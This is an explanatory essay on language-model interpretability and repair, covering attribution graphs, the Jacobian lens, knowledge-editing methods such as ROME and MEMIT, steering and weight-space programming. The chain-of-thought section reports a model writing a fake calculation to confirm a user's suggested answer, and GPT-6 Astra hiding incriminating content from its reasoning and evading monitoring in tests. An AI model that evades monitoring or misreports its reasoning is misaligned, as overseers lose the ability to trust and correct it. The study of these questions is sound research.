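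The researchers first train a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder copies activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what a layer does to its input. At layer ℓ it computes

aℓ = f(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

where xℓ is the residual stream, aℓ the list of feature strengths and ŷℓ the imitation of the layer's output. The matrices E and D are learned. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so a property that the original model passes along through several layers can appear once in the graph instead of many times. As with autoencoders, training rewards a close imitation with few active features.

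The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. This makes it a poor guide to the original, although the test cases were fairly hard because they excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

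Researchers therefore tailor the imitation to one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, measure the gap between each MLP layer's real output and the imitation's, and add that gap back as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The tailored version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way. The error terms contain whatever the features miss, and they have no description or traceable causes.

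Next comes the graph itself. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each arrow between two features carries a number:

influence = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature add up to its total input. If a feature for Texas received 4 from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for states and 1 from error terms, its total input would be 6, and a sixth of that would be unexplained.

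Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes nodes with little influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand, because no automatic grouping method proved good enough.

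The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

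In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" fed others that promote the names of capitals, and the two paths met at features that promote "Austin". Another path skipped the intermediate step, so the model used both methods at once.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals instead. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

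Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which guards against reading the result into the graph afterwards. They also point out that some of the agreement is trivial, because their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph's direct predictions. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

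Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, though they found the success rate hard to quantify. The published examples all come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

An addition problem from Ameisen and colleagues better shows how well such an explanation can predict a model's output. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths instead of adding digits and carrying. One set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and kept the same rough estimate. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends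 in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results were consistent with two parallel paths, but the explanation was not precise enough to predict the second answer.

Across many prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another feature correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The tailored model predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but its predictions were much worse many layers later because errors compound.

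### What the graphs leave out

Some of the failures have known causes. One is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to particular tokens, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, presented a way to explain attention patterns through features and add these explanations to the graphs.

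A graph can contain so many error terms that it doesn't explain the model's behavior. When the model refused a request for harmful software written in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They think this is unsurprising, since the transcoder had seen little text like it. This is a problem for operators, who often want a trace because an input was unusual.

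The third gap is that the graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model has features for declining to answer, and that features for well-known people and things suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer about someone it knew nothing about, one has to know why the features for declining were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but this method requires some idea of what to compare.

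Hosts can try the method themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Reading the graphs still takes a lot of time and effort.

### Reading intermediate steps as words

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a simpler instrument, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a list of words for any layer and position, and it does not depend on training a replacement model. The researchers estimate how a small change in a layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

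J = average of (change in final activations / change in this layer's activations)

Applying J to a layer's activations h, then using the model's own final step to convert the result into token scores, gives the words that h tends to make the model produce sooner or later. Averaging matters because it separates a general tendency to mention "spider" from the effect "spider" has in one particular sentence.

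For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with random substitutes, and the answer changed to match the substitute in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the direction for "ant" contains a bit of "6". In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

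These success rates improve on a handful of chosen examples because they include the failures. In a broader test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across sixteen kinds of question. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

The paper also shows that a model does much of its processing without these word-like directions, which make up at most 10% of the variation in its activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both tasks, so a word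 can be visible there without contributing to the output. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, it must keep track of the number of characters, yet no numbers appear in the lens.

Anthropic's summary of the work says that models do not need these directions to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. The lens may therefore be little help in finding out why a model got a single date wrong, but it is more promising when an answer went wrong halfway through several steps. It mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

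### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Reading it takes no special tools, so where the provider shows it, even customers who can use the model only through an interface have a kind of trace. The text can also be part of the computation, because the model processes its own earlier tokens when it produces the next one. But training does not ensure that the text describes how the model arrived at its answer.

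Lindsey and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with the graph of its internal computation. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed a different method. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do internally. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation confirming the suggestion, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose a suitable intermediate value. In a third case, the written steps matched the internal ones. A few examples cannot show how often each of these occurs, but they show that a plausible chain of thought is weak evidence about the computation behind it.

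Written reasoning can also leave things out. In an experiment with the Jacobian lens, researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but neither word appeared in the copied sentence.

This kind of trace is also more useful for some models than for others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. The model's longer safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which its staff instructed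 the model to evade monitoring, that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that there was no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The company concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

A model's architecture may make its written reasoning even less useful. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the computation can happen without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until no one could read a model's reasoning steps. Operators who used the chain of thought to diagnose one model's errors may therefore find it less reliable for diagnosing the next version's.

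### How much a partial explanation is worth

The second step of the argument is correct that a complete record does not explain an output, but people often draw the much stronger conclusion that no explanation is possible. In the Dallas experiment, researchers identified an intermediate step in a commercial model, replaced it and got the answer that their account predicted. This contradicts *The Guardian*'s claim that nobody can debug networks this way even in principle. It also counts against Worden's view that the only theory of a large network is the list of its weights, since "find the state, then its capital" is much shorter than that list. But this theory covers only one answer and leaves error terms unexplained, and the model also uses a shortcut alongside the steps it describes. Nobody has yet produced a complete explanation of an answer from a model of this size.

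Defenders of networks can reply that engineers rarely have a complete explanation of conventional systems either. The shop's engineer didn't know what the processor, the operating system or the compiler was doing while her program ran, and she didn't need to. The varying answers about Feynman are an even better example. The routines and servers that caused the variation run ordinary code written by people, yet many engineers believed a wrong explanation of how they behaved. If partial understanding is enough for a web shop or a server, demanding a full account of a network seems unfair.

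I think the reply is right about the standard but overlooks why partial understanding works in conventional code.

The engineer could ignore the rest of the shop's code because the delivery function had a clear boundary. Once the engineers at Thinking Machines Lab knew that batch size changed the order of addition, they could fix the order and expect the repair to hold for every prompt. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes only one prompt. It does not show which other prompts involve the same features, or when a shortcut will produce the answer instead.

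This may not matter much for diagnosis. If a trace suggested that a model had treated a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, the operator would know which inputs to test next and could start stating the unit in every request. Changing the model itself is harder, because whoever alters those features also needs to know what else depends on them.

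## Editing a fact or behaviour in the weights

Model editing means changing chosen weights to alter one fact or behaviour without ordinary retraining. It is meant to repair a network the way the engineer at the online shop repaired her code when she changed "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". She knew beforehand that the patch would affect only customers with baskets of exactly £50, who would stop paying for delivery, and she could undo it by putting the old symbol back.

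*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines four criteria that researchers commonly use to judge an edit. For example, somebody might edit an old model that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain so that it places him at Inter Miami.

| Criterion | Usual name | Test after the edit |
|---|---|---|
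| The edit works | Reliability or efficacy | "Lionel Messi plays for" leads to "Inter Miami" |
| It holds under rewording | Generalisation | "Which club employs Messi?" gets the same answer |
| It leaves the rest alone | Locality or specificity | Answers about other players' clubs stay as they were |
| Its consequences follow | Portability or ripple effects | Messi now works in the United States |

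An edit that is too narrow works only in the wording the editor used, and one that is too broad also changes other footballers' clubs to Miami. Conventional software can fail the last test too. A well-designed database stores each club's country once, so changing a player's club also updates the country where he works. If a badly designed one stores the country beside every player, someone has to correct it separately. Nobody designed a language model's weights to store facts in either of these ways.

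### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the subject's tokens, which tended to stop the model from answering "Seattle". Then they restored activations from a run without the noise, one at a time.

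Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLP layers in the middle of the network, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers look up facts about the subject.

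An MLP layer has two weight matrices, and ROME changes only the second, W. It treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of activations that enters W when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The value is the output, Wk, which carries the information the model retrieves about that subject. To change a fact, ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns a new value v for this key and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

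To get the key, the researchers run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and average the activations. To get v, they use gradient descent to adjust the layer's output, rather than its weights, until the model predicts the new answer. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Lionel Messi is a" close to what it was, so that the model still describes him as a footballer.

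### How an edit leaks into other facts

The simplest formula that stores the new value is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current output, kᵀ is the key written as a row, and kᵀk is the key's squared length. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The method is called "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of kᵀ.

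For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

If both keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so a key whose cosine with the edited key is 0.6 receives 60% of the change. For example, suppose a layer has a single output and weights W = (2, 1), and the keys are k = (1, 0) for Messi and q = (0.6, 0.8) for another player. Both keys produce an output of 2. Editing the weights to raise Messi's output to 5 gives W′ = (5, 1). The other player's output then rises by 1.8 to 3.8, which is 60% of Messi's rise of 3.

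ROME reduces this leakage by taking account of the other keys:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the sum of qqᵀ over a large sample of keys, which the researchers collect by running the model on Wikipedia text. It shows which directions are common among the keys, and its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the update away from the most common ones. If k and q are the only keys in the sample, the formula gives W′ = (5, −1.25), and the other player's output stays at exactly 2.

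That clean result depends on having no more keys than dimensions. With a third key, (0, 1), no update can make the edit without affecting q or the new key. The formula then passes 37% of the change to q and −29% to the third key. This minimises the sum of the squared leaks, but a real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so some leakage remains, much as switching off one neuron disturbed the other two features in the three-feature example.

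### From one edit to ten thousand

Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements, because a model might already have partly learned true ones. An edit counted as effective if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Of 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 99.9% were effective, and the model also favoured the new answer on 99.1% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

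A successor, MEMIT, handles many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived the update

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, the columns of K are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between wanted and present outputs. C₀ is the average of qqᵀ over a sample of existing keys, multiplied by a number λ that people choose. A larger λ protects old facts at the expense of new ones. ROME forces the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on each fact. It also divides the change among several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J), starting with the lowest and measuring the activations again after each step, because changing one layer alters what the later ones receive.

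| GPT-J on CounterFact | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in succession | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

ROME's scores here are no better than random guessing between the two answers. Its performance had begun to decline at 32 edits. MEMIT's result is impressive for a method based on a formula, but the model's score fell by nearly ten percentage points on facts the edits were not meant to change.

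Both methods store a fact in one direction only, so an operator who edits "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" must edit "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. Both also need a subject to serve as the key, and Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge. If a model mistakes pounds for kilograms, the fault is in a procedure, and no single subject's name would retrieve it.

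### Consequences that do not follow

The tests so far cover the edited fact and facts that should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tests facts that should change as a result of the edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do, and name Carminowe as a sibling when Prince is identified as "Prince Roger Nelson" or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still list Tyka as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

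The researchers counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the kind of fact. They did well on alternative names and much worse on logical consequences. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for famous ones, about which a model usually stores more facts that would have to change.

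In a sample of 200 cases where Meta's LLaMA failed to reflect a consequence of a ROME edit, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5%. In 45% it gave no real answer, writing something like "unknown", and in the rest it produced a new error.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average.

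Newer methods have improved on some of these tests more than on others. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, restricts each update to directions that the keys it must protect hardly use. *SUIT* (2025) tested it on 100 edits about famous subjects and found that when AlphaEdit added an answer to a list, such as a sibling of Prince, it kept every existing answer. But it got 21% of the logical consequences right, and none of those about a different subject, such as the founder of Paisley Park. The paper's own method got 26% right, but also none about a different subject. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that, averaged across typical methods, about 63% of the facts that should have changed did, and about 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went wrong.

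### Success in ordinary use

The early scores also overstate how often an edit corrects the answer a user sees. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time using six methods, and asked the questions again under ordinary test conditions. On average, 38.5% of the answers were now correct, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work.

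The main cause was how researchers had measured success. Many used teacher forcing, a training procedure in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first word wrong, it still sees "Wilhelm" before it predicts the second, which is help no user can supply. The old tests also stopped the model at the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, a judging model accepted 95.4% of answers cut off at that length but only 47.8% of answers that ran to their natural end. One edited model correctly named Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then kept repeating his name.

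Some users would forgive the repetition, and the average includes a method that succeeded only 1.2% of the time. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time on Llama 2 and 69.1% on Llama 3 8B. These rates are respectable but far too low for an engineer to apply an edit without checking the result. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that researchers widely use teacher forcing to evaluate edits, so high success rates in newer papers need the same caution.

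### Many edits in succession

An operator who corrects errors as they appear will edit the same weights many times. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits and then tested all of them. Across six methods and three models, 9.3% of the edits still worked. With ROME, 0.1% did. One form of fine-tuning kept 40.5% of its edits, but the model then answered fewer than one in ten unrelated questions correctly. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added module, left unrelated answers unchanged, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

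The toy layer shows how repairs can undo one another. The first edit raised Messi's output from 2 to 5 and accidentally raised the other player's from 2 to 3.8. If the editor uses the simple formula again to bring the other player back to 2, Messi's output falls to 3.92. If she then subtracts exactly what the first edit added, Messi's output drops to 0.92 and the other player's to 0.2. Both end up below their original value of 2 because the second edit, made to offset the first, is still in the weights. The only safe way back is to restore a saved copy of the original weights, which undoes every edit at once.

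Checking that the latest edit worked gives little warning of damage to the rest of the model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), ROME's new edits kept succeeding until the model collapsed. MEMIT, applied to GPT-J one fact at a time, steadily disturbed more neighbouring facts. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that each edit may slightly shift the probabilities of answers it was not meant to change, and that these shifts accumulate.

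*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also finds that editing all the facts together works better than editing them in succession. An operator could therefore keep the original weights and a list of corrections, and apply the whole list to those weights whenever it grows. This would avoid the decay from successive edits, but when Yang and colleagues tried various batch sizes on Llama 3 8B, including all 1,000 edits at once, fewer than 30% of the edits worked at every size.

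Researchers disagree about why repeated edits do so much damage. Ren and colleagues start from the fact that a layer's activations vary enormously in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the harm in a direction by

R = √n |c| / σ

where c is the shift that the edit causes in that direction and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations there over n samples. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ is about 128 million times the smallest, so a shift that would be negligible in one direction can swamp another. This shows that the weak directions are fragile, not that anything important depends on them, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

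Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, blame damage to the strongest directions instead, though they measure these in the weights rather than the activations. They report that their method, REVIVE, substantially preserves a model's general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits by shielding those directions from updates. If other groups confirm this, collapse is a defect of particular methods, not an inevitable result of editing. Ren and colleagues, however, found in their experiments that methods that changed the weights consistently damaged core abilities, and that retrieving the new fact from a separate store of text worked better under every condition they tried.

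### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME is based on the assumption that an editor should first find where a fact is stored and then edit it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues thought their results supported this, because the edits that held up best when prompts were reworded were in the same middle layers that causal tracing had identified on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at various layers, and tested whether edits worked better where the trace was stronger.

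Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits by whether they held up under rewording or by their effect on similar subjects. Tracing also helped little when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it.

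Editing a layer may change a fact even if the model does not store the fact there. One tentative explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replied that the method of localisation matters. Some components look up a fact, and others put it into the form a question requires. The second kind is easier to find because it acts directly on the output, but if an editor changes only those components, a question in another format can still elicit the old fact. The paper found that edits to the look-up stage were more robust across question formats. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also reports a benefit from choosing individual neurons. Its edits to GPT-J kept working at up to 800 facts, where ROME had failed.

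These answers still support using localisation to guide editing, but they don't support using causal tracing to localise. For operators, knowing which activations carried a mistake is not enough to determine which weights to change, and this also applies to the traces in the previous section.

### Steering instead of editing

A host can also change a model's behaviour while it runs and leave the weights as they are. Steering adds a chosen direction d to the activations h at some layer:

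h′ = h + αd

α sets the strength of the steering, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly. One common way to find d is to average the activations over texts that show a property, such as formal language, and subtract the average over texts that don't. Because the host can switch steering on for some requests and off for others, steering is more reversible than any series of weight edits.

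Adding a direction d with strength α still has side effects. If feature directions overlap, as superposition suggests, a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with d shifts by 0.1α. When α is 8, the shift is 0.8, nearly as large as the value of 1 for a fully active feature. Adding d at every token also changes sentences where the property is irrelevant.

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the desired behaviour in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting beat every other method of control, fine-tuning came second, and features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since used AxBench's ratings to argue that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the larger model. Even so, a host choosing between methods should compare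 steering with a well-written prompt, which is easier to try and is also available to interface customers.

### Whether anyone can foresee the side effects

The third step of the argument is that targeted edits always have side effects that nobody can foresee. Editing is clearly possible. When edits were made one at a time, ROME changed the model's preference between two answers in nearly every case, and Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects.

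Within one layer, an editor can calculate exactly how much an edit leaks into any key she names, but she can't list every key that future users' texts will produce or follow each leak through all the later layers. The shop's engineer could bound the effects of her patch because the delivery function took one number and compared it with 50. An editor of weights has to test a sample of other questions and hope that it includes those that matter. Better methods may make the leaks smaller, but none of those described here gives an upper limit on the leaks for inputs that nobody has tried. The third step is therefore right about foresight, at least for now.

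Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and from short facts with one right answer. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled the consequences of an edit better in larger models, so these results may understate how well editing works in the largest ones.

When an operator needs to correct one outdated fact, putting the right fact in the prompt usually works better than editing the weights and is easier to undo. The case for editing is stronger when a developer publishes weights for other people to run, because the developer cannot control what those people put in their prompts.

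## Reading and rewriting raw weights as if they were code

ROME can change what a layer returns for "Lionel Messi" without anyone knowing what the altered weights did before. Programmers usually read code before they change it, and they write the code they need if it doesn't exist. In 2026, researchers took two approaches to testing whether weights can be read, edited and written like code. One is to split a trained network's weight matrices into simple parts that people can read. The other is to give the raw numbers to a large language model and ask it to explain, repair or write them.

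### Splitting a weight matrix into simple parts

Attribution graphs explain a network through a replacement, such as a transcoder, that imitates its layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led by the interpretability company Goodfire, object that it is hard to relate such explanations to the weights that do the computing. This also makes it hard to know which weights to edit. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, instead writes each weight matrix as a sum:

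W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix, like the one that ROME adds to a layer. V determines which activations the part responds to, and U determines what it contributes to the output. Δ is what remains of the weight matrix after the parts are subtracted.

The network that stored three features in two neurons gives a small example. Its output weights form a matrix with one row each for A, B and C, and each row is a rank-one part. When only A is active, the three sums are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the final step turns the negative sums into zeros. Deleting the part for B changes B's sum from −1/2 to 0, but its reading stays 0. Deleting the part for C, both parts, or any fraction of either also leaves the readings unchanged, so only the part for A matters on this input.

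The engineer who already knew the directions deleted exactly this part. Parameter decomposition tries to find such parts when nobody knows the directions. It can find more parts than a matrix has columns (here, three parts for two columns), which is necessary if features are in superposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for the parts:

- They add up to the network's original weights (parameter faithfulness).
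- As few of them as possible matter for the output on any one input (minimality).
- Every set of parts that includes the ones that matter is enough to compute the output (mechanistic faithfulness).
- Each part contains as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Otherwise, somebody could call the whole network one part and declare the job finished.

The third requirement is strict enough to identify parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. A test that removes all the apparently idle parts at once would miss both, while under the third requirement both count as important.

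To apply the rule, the researchers train a second network that gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A part with g = 1 must stay at full strength, one with g = 0.3 may be reduced to any strength between 30% and 100%, and one with g = 0 may be removed entirely. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so training samples some at random and also searches for the one that does the most damage, which is why the method is called adversarial.

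### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then decomposed 24 of its weight matrices into parts, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into token scores. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and on average 205 of them, or 2.1%, mattered for any one token. Many responded to recognisable kinds of text. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts in attention layers usually spread across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer, so the readable divisions did not match those in the architecture.

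The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the parts but without the remainder Δ, the loss was 2.72, so the parts together account for nearly everything the model does. When the researchers kept only the parts with an importance above zero for each token, the loss rose to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training computation. The 2% of parts that a person would read for a given token therefore leave out a good deal of what the model does.

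Random removals of the supposedly unimportant parts raised the loss only to 2.84, but deliberately chosen ones did more damage. The KL divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

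The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emotions, which they describe as a proof of concept for predictable editing. As in ordinary debugging, they read the algorithm before changing it. Other editing methods lack an upper limit on side effects. One hand edit to a small model can't provide that limit, but it suggests a way to look for one. An editor who knows which parts she is changing can search for the texts where those parts affect the model's output.

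### A patch for a model that repeats itself

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post claiming that large language models can read and write weights directly, without gradient descent. They called this weight-space programming and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reviewed the post's eight experiments and separated the well-measured results from the anecdotes. In some experiments Astra could use much more than the weights, by running Python code or making a limited number of forward passes (running the network on chosen inputs).

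| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four small networks play | Weights only | 4 of 4 right |
| Repair a network that controls a car | Weights, no tools | Successes rose from 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks for three simple video games | One written reply, no tools | 517 points in Breakout |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size; 26–43% without forward passes |
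| Name the training language of three small text models | Python | 6 of 6 right, with little confidence |
| Pick the flattering model from a pair | Python, and later attention patterns | 0 of 4 from the weights, then 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model at mathematics | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

In the remaining experiment, Astra correctly named the shapes that three small image generators draw. The software developer Matthew Honnibal called the post misleading. According to the summary of his critique in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), the phrase "natively reading weights" covers very different set-ups. Only three experiments worked from raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model used Python.

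The mathematics result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model with about 800 million parameters, reasons in writing before it answers and often gets stuck repeating the same passage. The researchers cut off its answers at 32,768 tokens, and 93% of its answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 hit that limit.

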